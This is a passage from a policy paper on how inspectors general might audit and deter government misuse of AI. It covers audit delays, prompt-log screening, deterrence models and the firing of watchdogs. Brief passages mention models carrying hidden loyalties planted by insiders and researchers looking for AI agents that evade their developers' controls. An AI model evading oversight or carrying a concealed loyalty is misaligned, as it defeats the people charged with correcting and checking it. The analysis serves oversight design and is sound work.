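
IGs have also audited long programmes while they were under way. Stuart Bowen, the special IG for Iraq reconstruction from 2004 to 2013, kept auditors in Baghdad and reviewed projects that contractors were still building. In April 2006 his office reported that the United States had spent about $186 million on a plan for some 150 health clinics, and that contractors had finished six. Three months later it reported that a children's hospital in Basrah, budgeted at $50 million, would cost roughly three times as much, and that the US aid agency had failed to report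 the overrun properly.

Both audits came out while officials could still decide how to spend the remaining money and who should do the work. The hospital eventually opened in 2010. But the audits could not recover the two years lost on the clinics. They also depended on construction being slow, since an auditor can visit a half-built clinic months after work began and compare it with the contract.

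The Pentagon's IG has a quicker tool for urgent problems, the management advisory, which is a short warning that auditors can send before they finish the rest of their work. In November 2023, the office used one to warn that US units coordinating arms shipments to Ukraine were not protecting sensitive information about the shipments. In a follow-up published in October 2024, while the shipments were still going on, the office found that the units had written new procedures and improved their security.

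An earlier advisory had less effect. In February 2023, long before Hegseth's message, the IG warned the whole department that staff were using unapproved messaging apps for official business, and made 16 recommendations, including a comprehensive policy and regular training. Nine were still open almost three years later, when the IG reported on the Signal messages. The office had issued seven reports touching on such practices in the five years before that report.

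### Pandemic warnings and checks before payment

Pandemic relief tested early warnings on a much larger scale. Congress passed its main relief law on 27 March 2020 and told agencies to pay quickly. On 8 May the IG of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, published a "flash report" on problems in its largest new loan programme. On 26 May the Labor Department's IG warned that a new unemployment benefit relied on applicants' own word that they qualified. The small-business IG followed on 28 July with an alert about signs of serious fraud in disaster loans.

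These warnings were fast by the standards of IG work. The one about unemployment benefits came 60 days after the law passed, while most of the money was still unspent. But the IG could not make the states ask applicants for evidence of past work, and Congress did not require that evidence until 27 December, 215 days after the warning. In 2023 the two IGs estimated fraud and improper payments in these loan and unemployment programmes at nearly $400 billion. Improper payments include honest mistakes, so the amount stolen was lower.

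The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) later estimated what a check before payment would have caught. Dieffenbach (2026), its executive director, describes PRAC as a body of 19 federal IGs. For its June 2025 *Fraud Prevention Alert*, PRAC took a random sample of 662,000 identity records from 67.5 million funded applications. It asked the Social Security Administration whether each applicant's Social Security number was genuine and whether it matched the name and, where available, the date of birth.

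The answers came back in less than a week and showed problems with 23,854 records, or 3.6 per cent. PRAC's analysts then drew repeated samples from these results and estimated that, across all the applications, the programmes had paid about $79 billion to applicants using more than 1.4 million stolen or invalid numbers.

The estimate has errors in both directions. Some mismatches were innocent, such as a first name and surname in the wrong order, and PRAC could not tell how many. But 87 per cent of the sampled records from the largest loan programme lacked a date of birth, which made false identities harder to spot. PRAC also left out 11,514 records whose owners had since died, because it did not yet know whether they had been alive when somebody applied in their names.

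Even at face value, $79 billion is only about a fifth of the nearly $400 billion. The two figures overlap and measure different things, but an identity check could not have caught everyone who used their real name but lied about a business or a job. It could still have stopped a large amount of money from being paid out. Instead, investigators now have to find the recipients and prove their cases one by one.

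Technology has made such checks faster. Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026) reported that PRAC had trained an AI tool on more than five million relief applications. The tool can review 20,000 applications a second and flag suspicious ones before payment. At that rate, it could screen all 67.5 million applications in under an hour. The legal preparation is slower. PRAC warned that agencies can take a long time to agree on sharing identity data, and urged them to reach those agreements before the next emergency.

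The pandemic example shows that IGs can help prevent harm without taking over a programme, by supplying the tools and letting the agency refuse payment. An AI project might similarly hold certain requests to the model until software had checked them. But the pandemic tool is used to find outsiders deceiving an agency that wants to catch them. If officials misused the model, the agency itself might ignore the flag or switch off the check. The software would also have no equivalent of the Social Security records in which to look up whether an official's order was lawful.

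### Alarm speed and report speed

An inspector general can raise an alarm on the basis of a single credible complaint, warning someone who can act that something may be wrong. Before issuing a final report, the inspector general has to establish who did what and answer the agency's objections. In the Ukraine case, Atkinson wrote to Congress 46 days after the telephone call, and in the unemployment case the alarm came 60 days after the law passed. The three final reports cited at the start took between 262 and 2,836 days.

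Neither is fast enough for misuse that becomes irreversible within days, such as copying a model's weights. Atkinson took two weeks just to assess the complaint.

Alarms are most useful when the window lasts months. Suppose officials begin spying on opposition activists six months before an election. An alarm on day 46 would leave more than four months to close the programme, while a report on day 262 would arrive after the vote. Under the exponential model, that alarm has about a 22 per cent chance of arriving in time if windows last 30 days on average, and about 88 per cent if they average a year.

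With the one-year average, a report as fast as the one on the Signal messages would have roughly an even chance, and one as slow as the Page review would have about a 4 per cent chance. Reports that slow would mainly help against misuses that unfold over several years, and only if somebody noticed them early.

IGs can shorten part of this delay by sending what they know before they finish their inquiries. This would produce more false alarms, which could halt legitimate work. But the people who received the warnings caused much of the delay. Maguire had the Ukraine complaint for 30 days before Congress saw it, twice as long as Atkinson took to assess it. Congress took more than three times as long to act on the unemployment warning as the Labor Department's IG had taken to issue it.

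## Could an inspector general recognise misuse of AI in the records it sees?

A fast review helps only if the IG examines records that would show the misuse. Four IG reviews of AI in the Energy, Treasury and Defense departments, published between November 2024 and May 2026, were designed to check plans, deadlines, policies and access forms, not what officials had asked an AI system to do. They were largely compliance audits, which check whether conduct followed the applicable laws, rules and procedures, but an official can misuse a model while following every procedure.

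### Audits of plans and deadlines

Congress ordered two of the four audits. A December 2022 law told intelligence agencies to adopt AI and told their IGs to audit progress within two years. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered the Energy Department's intelligence office. The auditors found that the office had met one of 13 requirements. Eleven others depended on policies and guidance that the Director of National Intelligence had not yet issued. The last was a report to Congress, which was more than a year overdue.

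The office was already using AI from other agencies, so its staff could have misused it. But the auditors examined how far the office had adopted AI and what was hindering adoption. They also excluded AI that the department's national laboratories develop for other intelligence agencies with those agencies' money, so the audit would not have covered a classified project of that kind.

Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers to its Accelerated Adoption* (2025) dealt with the same law. Treasury's intelligence office had no AI that it could misuse. It had carried out three of the seven provisions for which it was mainly responsible. Two of the three were late, including a report that reached Congress 33 days after the deadline.

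The Treasury auditors used interviews and emails to work out why the deadline was missed. The acting chief information officer had thought he was writing only part of the report, and learned on the day it was due that he was responsible for all of it. An IG could use the same method to establish who told an engineer to run a model against a senator's staff, and when.

The Defense Department IG's evaluation was initially meant to cover, among other things, how the department's Chief Digital and AI Office buys and develops AI. According to DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the evaluators dropped this part, leaving it for a possible later review, when they found that basic policy was unfinished. They read documents and interviewed officials from four offices. A charter due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later,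 and over 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations the new office had replaced.

Unclear duties would make misuse harder to investigate, because an IG cannot easily show that an official exceeded their authority if no document defines it. But the evaluators would not have found a secret order by reading draft policies. In a DoD OIG press release, Robert Storch, the IG at the time, called the report "an important first step".

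### The Advana audit

The office later audited a working system, Advana, a repository that held about 65.7 petabytes of Defense Department data in May 2025. Officials analyse the data partly with AI tools. DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), which uses the department's new secondary name, the Department of War, examined whether data arriving in Advana from non-financial systems were reliable. The auditors tested 20 security controls by reading policies and forms, interviewing staff, watching how transfer errors were handled and checking logs of data transfers from three systems.

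They found that 78 of the 387 source systems had no data-sharing agreement. They also checked the access forms of 29 privileged users, who could change how data moved into Advana, and found that 26 forms did not support that access. Most of these lacked a signature. Fourteen belonged to contractors whose access should have expired, in one case in May 2019.

This audit could have exposed misuse by someone whose permission had lapsed or who never had it, but it would have missed misuse by an official with a complete form. The auditors did not check Advana's outputs. The one audit-logging control they tested, which they rated effective, requires only that an organisation have a policy and procedures. The audit began in July 2024, and the report came out 22 months later.

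Managers satisfied the IG on two of the twelve recommendations. They said they accepted five more, but the IG found their answers incomplete. They openly disagreed with four, and the department has redacted their reply to the remaining one. The IG classed these last ten as unresolved and asked for new answers within 30 days. MeriTalk reported that managers did not agree with the ten, although they said they accepted five of them.

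Managers objected to writing agreements for the 78 systems because they were trying to open the data, as far as possible, to "any authorized user for any authorized purpose". As access widens, an IG can learn less about misuse from a list of who has it, and would have to find out why somebody searched for a particular person.

In 2026, before the audit came out, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to separate Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform for warfighting and intelligence. The Department of War announced that the platform had received a clean opinion from an independent examination covering 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. The opinion concerns controls over financial reporting, so the platform could have received it even if an official had spent those seven months searching it for information about a political rival.

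### The 2026 follow-up and the GAO survey

On 29 June 2026 the Defense IG announced another review. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) has the narrow aim of finding the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports. One is the 2024 evaluation of the Chief Digital and AI Office, and two concern quantum technologies. The other two, which are secret, cover the intelligence agencies' use of language technology and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's adoption of Maven, a military AI system for analysing imagery.

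In preparing those secret reports, the IG's staff may have examined how people used AI, but the public can see only the titles. The announcement does not mention frontier models, although the office may change the aim as the work proceeds. As planned, the follow-up could show whether managers kept their promises about policy, but it would uncover misuse only by accident.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which published its own review on 14 October 2026, works for Congress and is not an inspector general. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes how GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about ten AI projects. The department had more than 300 such projects under way.

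The GAO found that the division in charge of "responsible AI", the department's term for its ethical and safety principles, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April, and that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If nobody monitors a system in use, an IG who arrives later may find few records of how people used or misused it. The GAO's framework of good practice for federal AI already includes continuous monitoring, so an IG could audit a project against that framework before anyone complained.

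A survey can reveal gaps that officials are willing to admit, but someone misusing a project would be unlikely to admit it in one. The department accepted both GAO recommendations, on staffing and on a charter for the council. It had carried out neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* why such reviews will get harder. The outer box is secrecy, since classification hides national security decisions from the public and much of Congress, and courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally cannot see how it reached a result. When officials rely on AI for a secret decision, outsiders cannot see the decision and the officials cannot fully explain it.

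An IG can often see how an agency used a model, since the law gives IGs access to most classified records. The IG can't see how the model produced its output, but may not need to for many misuses. If an official tells a model to read a senator's emails and the model returns them, the instruction and the result are enough to prove the abuse.

The inner box matters more when an official blames the system. Suppose a model ranks 500 people as possible spies and puts a critical journalist near the top. The official who orders surveillance says he just followed the ranking. The IG would have to find out whether the journalist ranked high because of real evidence, an error or something an insider had trained into the model. A hidden loyalty would be even harder to find, because every instruction in the log might be proper. Investigators would have to test the model itself, for instance by changing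 the names in the same file and seeing whether the ranking changed.

Deeks counts IGs among the existing checks on secret decisions, along with Congress, the courts, government lawyers and whistleblowers, but she does not expect any one of them to solve the problem. She proposes that Congress require reports on national security AI, or pass a law on high-risk uses modelled on the covert action statute. She also suggests a joint committee of Congress with permanent expert staff. These measures would let more people see how agencies use AI in secret, but they would help explain the AI systems themselves only as far as the experts could test them.

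### A misuse with perfect paperwork

Suppose the official who ordered the break-in decides to be more careful. His agency has a model that searches lawfully collected messages, and staff are allowed to use it for foreign intelligence. He opens a case on a foreign lobbyist who has written to the senator's office. His access form is complete and current, and he has a certificate for the required training. The agency has a data-sharing agreement for the messages and a valid authorisation for the model, and a lawyer has approved searches about the lobbyist.

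The official then asks the model for everything the senator's staff have written about a planned inquiry into his project, and for signs that any of them have debts or are having affairs.

An auditor who checks the five documents will find nothing wrong. The abuse is that the official asked for something outside the purpose the lawyer approved. A reviewer has to compare the approval with records of use to see this.

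| Record | What it would show in this case | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including standing instructions to the model | Requests about the staff's plans and private lives | The official may split the job into innocent-looking requests |
| Outputs | A summary of the planned inquiry and a list of debts | The log may not show who later received a copy |
| Tool calls, the actions a model takes in other software | Searches of nine staff members' messages and one search about the lobbyist | The log may list a search but not the files it returned |
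| Model versions | Whether he used the approved model or one without its safeguards | A label does not prove which weights were running |
| Identities | The person who started the job and any AI agents that worked on it | Several people may share an account |
| Approvals | Permission for searches about one lobbyist, with date and wording | The lawyer may have approved something as broad as "foreign influence" |

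The tool calls would probably be the hardest records to explain away. An official can write prompts in the language of counterintelligence, but a case about a lobbyist does not normally require searching nine staff members' messages about an inquiry into the official's own work. Reviewers could quickly compare each search with its approval if every record carried the time and a shared job number. Without these, they would have to guess which approval applied.

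The records also have to be kept, and an official who runs a project may be able to delete its logs or shorten how long it keeps them. Storing a copy outside the project, where its managers cannot alter it, would prevent the kind of loss that weakened the review of Hegseth's Signal messages.

Overseers need the original records as well as a written account of them. Emil Michael of the Pentagon said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Such drafts may be accurate, but if the official in the example wrote the instructions for a report on his own project, he could tell the model to describe the approved case and leave out the searches of the staff.

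### A fuller record than a conversation

AI use can also make misuse easier to prove. Two officials can agree in person to run an unlawful search and leave no record, and they can later decline to be interviewed, as some witnesses did in the review of President Bush's surveillance programme. An official who gives the job to a model has to put the request into words, and the system can save those words and every step the model takes.

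Logs partly answer the worry that AI will remove the engineers who might have complained. A log can contain more detail than a witness remembers, and investigators can read it without having to persuade a witness to talk. But an engineer troubled by an order can go to the IG unprompted, whereas a log helps only if someone examines it and knows what to look for.

The main difficulty is quantity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 reported uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, nearly double the 571 reported in 2023, and one use can involve thousands of people. Advana's managers told the IG that more than 10,000 users could manage connections to the platform, too many to review individually.

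If 10,000 officials each sent a model 20 prompts every working day, they would send 200,000 prompts a day. A person reading one prompt a minute for eight hours would read 480, so reading them all would take about 417 people.

Random checks would not help much. Over a month of 20 working days, the officials would send 4 million prompts. If 20 of these belonged to the misuse and reviewers read 10,000 at random, the chance of their seeing at least one would be

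1 − (1 − 20/4,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 per cent.

An AI tool could screen every prompt. If it flagged 90 per cent of the improper prompts and 0.1 per cent of the rest, reviewers would receive about 18 real cases and 4,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 670 hours, or a month's work for about four people. An IG's office could manage that, and would have a good chance of finding the official.

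The 90 per cent figure is the weakest of these assumptions, because an official who knew about the screening would try to make his requests look routine. If the tool caught only 5 per cent of disguised prompts, it would still flag one of the 20 on average. But disguised requests from the same person would tend to resemble each other, so a tool that missed one would probably miss most of them. Screening the model's tool calls as well as the prompts would make evasion harder, because the official would have to disguise the searches too.

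Oversight bodies already use AI for related work. The GAO has a language-model tool that helps its auditors search and summarise findings from audits of organisations that spend federal money. The pandemic watchdog's tool flags suspicious applications for payment. Neither tool analyses the logs of AI systems. Investigators would need known cases of misuse to test a tool that did, and they have few.

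### Help from the supplier

OpenAI has offered to fill part of this gap. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published on 18 August, promises $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to the public bodies that oversee government. Over the following year, the company also plans to work with these bodies to test tools for examining the inputs, outputs and tool use behind decisions that officials made with AI. These are largely the records that would expose the official in the example.

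OpenAI argues that small teams using methods designed for paper records cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and the arithmetic above supports this. The company also knows better than most auditors how its models record their work, and few IG offices could build review tools alone.

But OpenAI supplies AI for national security work, so it would be equipping the inspectors general who oversee its own customers. An IG might find that an agency had misused an OpenAI model, that the model's safeguards had failed or that the company had missed warning signs. Any of these findings could lose OpenAI a contract or embarrass a client. The company would therefore have a reason to build tools that were better at finding users' mistakes than at finding its own. Credits could also make an IG's office dependent on the products it has to judge.

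OpenAI's announcement does not discuss this conflict, though it includes some protections. The oversight bodies would control the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials could see, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. These terms do not address what a tool fails to flag. If one company had trained both the agency's model and the tool for checking it, the same flaw or hidden loyalty could affect both.

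The offer is also small. At the daily rate OpenAI spent searching its own records after the Medicare breach, $5 million would last less than ten days.

An IG could accept the training without relying on the supplier. The office could run a second tool from a rival company, or a model on its own computers, and compare what each flagged. It could also hide invented examples of misuse among real records and count how many each tool found. This would show whether a supplier's tool was worse at finding misuse of the supplier's own models than of other companies' models.

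## Can the prospect of a later audit deter misuse?

An audit that comes too late to stop one misuse may still prevent others. Many people declare their income honestly because a tax inspector might check it years later. If the official in the example expected an IG to read the project's logs and send them to prosecutors, he might never order the break-in to the senator's accounts, even though the review would take nine months.

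Deterrence is the best argument for after-the-fact auditing, and it applies even to the fastest misuses. An official can copy a model's weights in a few hours, but fear of punishment can affect whether he decides to do so. An IG may also influence thousands of officials by examining a few cases.

### The deterrence condition

A rational official refrains from misuse when the expected sanction is larger than the gain:

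qF > G

Here q is the chance that the official is caught and punished, F is the sanction and G is the gain from the misuse. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. F can include dismissal and disgrace as well as prison. For simplicity, the examples below measure both F and G in years of prison, so a gain of one year is one that the official would serve up to a year in prison to get.

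Suppose the senator's emails are worth a year in prison to the official, and he would face five years if convicted. He refrains if he puts q, his chance of being convicted, above 20 per cent. The random checks described earlier would not stop him, because they had only about a 5 per cent chance of turning up any of his prompts in a month. An AI tool that was almost certain to flag at least one of his prompts might deter him if he believed that prosecutors would convict at least a quarter of the officials it caught.

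The official acts on his own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Monitoring can therefore deter him only if he knows about it, though secret monitoring could still catch him. A classified project would have to tell its staff that an outside office keeps and reads their logs, but could keep the details of the screening secret.

### Evidence from roads and town halls

The best evidence on whether audits deter comes from public spending. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited 4 per cent of such projects. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials announced that an audit was certain. Olken then compared each village's accounts with engineers' independent estimates of what its road should have cost.

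The guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, enough to justify their cost. The announcement changed how villages spent the money, which is direct evidence of deterrence. But the change was modest for such a large increase in the chance of an audit, and money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming.

Olken also found that inviting more villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) re-examined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that participation had reduced losses substantially in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that people may put less effort into watching officials when they trust an auditor to do it. Engineers on an AI project might likewise keep quiet if they assumed that the IG was reading the logs. The effect may be weaker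 among engineers, because an engineer who receives an unlawful order is personally at risk, unlike a villager who skips a meeting.

In 2003 Brazil's government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, which offers a national-scale test of whether the prospect of an audit deters misuse. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible, and each had about a 1.3 per cent chance of selection in a given lottery. The chance of being selected at least once in ten lotteries was therefore about 12 per cent.

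Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to compare municipalities that auditors had already visited with others. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20 per cent. Both figures are relative changes, unlike Olken's eight percentage points. The comparison leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery had on all eligible municipalities, so the programme may have reduced corruption by more than 8 per cent.

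In the economists' model, most of the reduction comes from a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This makes the result more relevant to an AI project, whose managers do not stand for election.

However, Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that senior Brazilian bureaucrats stayed in office even when auditors uncovered strong evidence of corruption. If other officials notice this, they will lower their estimate of q, no matter how good the auditors are.

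### Avoiding what auditors check

Audits can also change behaviour for the worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compares public purchasing in Chile by organisations on either side of a cut-off for being audited. Audits led officials to hold fewer auctions, which reduced competition between suppliers and made small, local and existing contractors more likely to win.

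The reason was that auctions involve more steps than contracts awarded directly to a supplier, which gave auditors more to check. They made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract, and found twice as many infractions. The working-paper version of *Distortion by Audit* reports that officials regarded the consequences of an infraction as severe. Even honest officials could therefore reduce their risk by choosing direct contracts, which were less transparent. As the economists wrote for the Cato Institute, this went against the goals of the purchasing rules that the audits were meant to enforce.

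An AI project could easily create the same incentive. Suppose officials can use its model through a formal system, which requires a written purpose and a second signature, or through an engineers' test console, which requires neither. Auditors who count missing signatures will find faults only in the formal system. Officials who want to avoid trouble will move to the console, which leaves fewer records for an IG to review later.

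An IG could reduce this problem by checking the console just as closely and asking officials to explain why they used it. Auditors would also have to treat a missing signature as less serious than a search with no lawful purpose.

### Later punishment or earlier rules

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether punishment after an accident works better than rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer. Shavell was writing about private parties who have to pay damages. For officials who deliberately misuse AI, prison and dismissal would largely take the place of damages.

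One reason to punish misuse afterwards, rather than write detailed rules in advance, is that the staff of a frontier AI project usually know more than Congress about which uses are dangerous. Detailed rules would probably ban some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. But some misuses require little expertise to define. Congress would not need to understand how a model works to forbid anyone to copy its weights out of the project without outside approval.

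For the most serious misuses, offenders' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer rules that apply before harm occurs. In Shavell's theory, a person who cannot pay for all the harm he causes has too little reason to avoid it. An official can lose his job, savings and freedom, but those losses are tiny compared with the harm from a stolen model or a rigged election.

An official's risk of getting caught depends on the kind of misuse. One who sends improper prompts through a logged system may run a high risk, but one who plants a hidden loyalty in a model may expect that nobody will ever find it. Secrecy would protect both officials from journalists and private lawsuits.

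For everyday use, later punishment is cheaper to administer than prior approval, because an IG needs to investigate only suspicious cases, whereas prior approval requires a review every time. Approving every prompt in the earlier example would take hundreds of reviewers. But moving a model's weights may be necessary only a few times a year, so approval in advance would be affordable.

These factors support later audits for ordinary searches and summaries, and prior approval for a few actions whose harm would exceed any possible punishment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell likewise concludes that using both methods is generally better than relying on one.

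### When success prevents punishment

The calculation changes if a successful misuse lets the official disable the people who would punish him. He might use stolen emails to blackmail the senators who oversee the project, or help a leader take control of the prosecutors. He then needs to fear punishment only if the attempt fails. If s is the chance of success, and q is the chance of detection and punishment after a failed attempt, the expected sanction falls from qF to

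q(1 − s)F

Because the official gains only if he succeeds, his expected gain is sG.

Suppose he faces 20 years in prison, puts q at 50 per cent and values success at five years. The table shows how the comparison changes with his chance of success.

| Chance of success | Expected gain, years | Expected sanction if success does not protect him | Expected sanction if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
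| 30% | 1.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 10 | 1 |

If success does not protect him from punishment, he never goes ahead, because the expected sanction is always at least twice the gain. If it does, he goes ahead once his chance of success exceeds two-thirds. Better auditing can raise this threshold only to a limited extent. Even if punishment after a failed attempt were certain, he would still go ahead if his chance of success exceeded 80 per cent. A more capable model can weaken deterrence by raising his chance of success, which both increases the expected gain and lowers the expected sanction.

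But success rarely removes every threat. A later government might prosecute, or an ally might change sides. Suppose he still faces a 10 per cent chance of punishment if he succeeds. At a 70 per cent chance of success, his expected sanction rises from 3 years to 4.4, which exceeds his expected gain of 3.5, so he refrains. A copy of the logs kept outside the project could therefore deter him even if nobody could use it for years.

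### Removing the watchdog

Unlike the village officials in Indonesia and the mayors in Brazil, who could not dismiss their auditors, a US president can dismiss most inspectors general of major departments. On 24 January 2025, President Trump's staff dismissed 17 of them by email, effective immediately, citing "changing priorities". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. One of the 17 was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office would have covered the AI project in the example. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026.

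Eight of the IGs sued because Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the case-specific reasons that the law requires. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes agreed that he had broken the law. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. But she refused to reinstate them. She held that losing 30 days in office did not amount to the irreparable harm they had to show, and noted that Trump could dismiss them again after giving notice.

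The court found a breach of the notice rule 243 days after the dismissals, eight times the length of the required notice. An official who wanted to end an investigation could expect a dismissed IG to stay dismissed, even if a judge later found that the President had acted unlawfully.

Reyes left open whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict the removal of IGs at all, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that Congress could not prevent the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

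That decision does not settle the IGs' case, because the Inspector General Act requires only notice and reasons for a removal. The government could still cite *Slaughter* to argue that the President alone controls removal and that even this requirement is unconstitutional. As of 22 July 2026, the court's docket showed no appeal of Reyes's order, and she had told both sides how to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

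Some lawyers consider the President's power over IGs a safeguard. America First Legal, a conservative group, supported a brief by Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG, who argued that the President may remove IGs at will and that limits on this power would make officials less accountable. It is reasonable to want an elected person to be able to remove a bad IG, since voters do not choose IGs and some IGs' agents can carry guns and make arrests, but the notice rule still allows the President to do so.

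Other dismissals and cuts followed critical work by IGs. In February 2025 the IG of the US Agency for International Development was fired within days of publishing a report on the administration's dismantling of the agency. The White House gave no reason, according to TRT World's *USAID watchdog fired after critical report on agency’s dismantling*.

In October 2026, the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo reported in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* that the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency was moving to cut his IG's budget by more than 60 per cent. The office had earlier been involved in an inquiry into whether he improperly obtained the mortgage records of prominent Democrats. Its staff told Congress that they would have to stop nearly all criminal investigations. Other IGs have reason to notice the timing, though it does not prove retaliation in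 either case.

A president can also weaken an office by choosing its next head. Mark Greenblatt, who was the Interior Department's IG until Trump fired him, told Public Domain's *Profiles of the Purge* that he feared loyalists would come in and a later president would then replace them with loyalists of his or her own. The new IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs had been a senior adviser to the department's Secretary.

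Alms and Katz (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, found that the IG offices of cabinet departments issued, on average, 15 per cent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. A long government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 may explain part of the drop.

An IG's office can still issue findings against senior officials after its inspector general is dismissed. Ten months after Storch's dismissal, the Defense Department's office found that Hegseth had broken department rules with his Signal messages. But Hegseth kept his job, so the finding may have done little to raise other officials' estimates of q. If a president protects allies in this way, the chance of punishment can fall for them while remaining high for everyone else.

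### Pardons, immunity and later governments

A president can also remove the threat of punishment by pardoning people for federal crimes before they are charged, and could promise a helper a pardon in advance. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and presumptive immunity for other official acts. That immunity does not extend to subordinates, but a pardon can protect them from federal prosecution.

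Neither protection is complete. A pardon does not cover crimes under state law, and a helper cannot be sure that the President will grant a promised pardon. Officials without a pardon can be prosecuted for most federal crimes for up to five years afterward. A new administration could therefore, in its first year, still charge an official for something he did at the start of the previous four-year term. If the President won a second term, the time limit might run out before a new administration took office.

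### The people a plot needs

One could reply that a leader still needs helpers, such as the two engineers in the example. Helpers would gain much less than the leader if the misuse succeeded, and would still fear prison if it failed.

In the earlier example, the leader values success at five years and acts once the chance of success exceeds two-thirds. An engineer who expects a promotion worth half a year, and who faces the same 20-year sentence and 50 per cent chance of punishment, would take part only if the chance of success exceeded about 95 per cent. Since the plot may be impossible without her, her fear can deter the leader too.

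The number of people involved also affects the chance that somebody reports the plot. If each participant independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent with two participants and 65 per cent with ten. In practice, colleagues influence each other. One refusal may encourage others, but people may also stay silent because everyone around them does.

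Subordinates also have to know that an order is unlawful. A lawyer's signature may persuade them that it is lawful, as the White House Counsel's signature reassured the NSA during President Bush's surveillance programme. If AI can do the engineers' work, the leader may not need to persuade them.

If the engineer also expected to lose her job for refusing, and considered that as bad as two years in prison, she would take part once the chance of success exceeded about 76 per cent. Laws that protect employees from dismissal therefore strengthen deterrence, even though they do not improve the audits.

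The courts have not settled how strong that protection is. On 26 October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey, a critic of Trump. According to ABC News' *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*, the government relied on *Slaughter* and the immunity decision, but Furman found that neither applied to officers of her rank. The department plans to appeal.

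Other employees have done less well so far. In March 2026 the board that hears federal workers' appeals held that the Attorney General can fire immigration judges and similar officers without restriction. In June the full Federal Circuit was reported to be taking up the decision for review (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing*). Nine former FBI employees who had worked on investigations of Trump sued over their dismissals in October (Summers and Lucas, 2026, *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI*).

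Comey won her case 15 months after losing her job, and the judge awarded her back pay only until December 2025, when she took a new job. An engineer deciding whether to refuse an order would have to consider that they might go without a salary for a similar period and still lose in court.

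## What would overseers working inside an AI project see and do?

An engineer who reports an unlawful order risks her job, and a project that relies on AI agents may have no engineer to report it. Embedded overseers could partly fill that gap. They are independent reviewers who have nearly the same continuing access as an employee to the systems, staff and records of the body they oversee. If one had been on duty in the classified project on the evening of the break-in, they might have seen the model start work on the senator's accounts.

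In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in their offices in roughly this way. The researchers were looking for AI agents that evade their developers' controls, not for officials who misuse a model. But the trials give some evidence of how much such overseers can see and who decides what they may publish.

### Access, length and publication

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examine how a company could host such evaluators. The paper appeared in September 2026, and most of its authors were at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. They want evaluators to draw on three sources of evidence:

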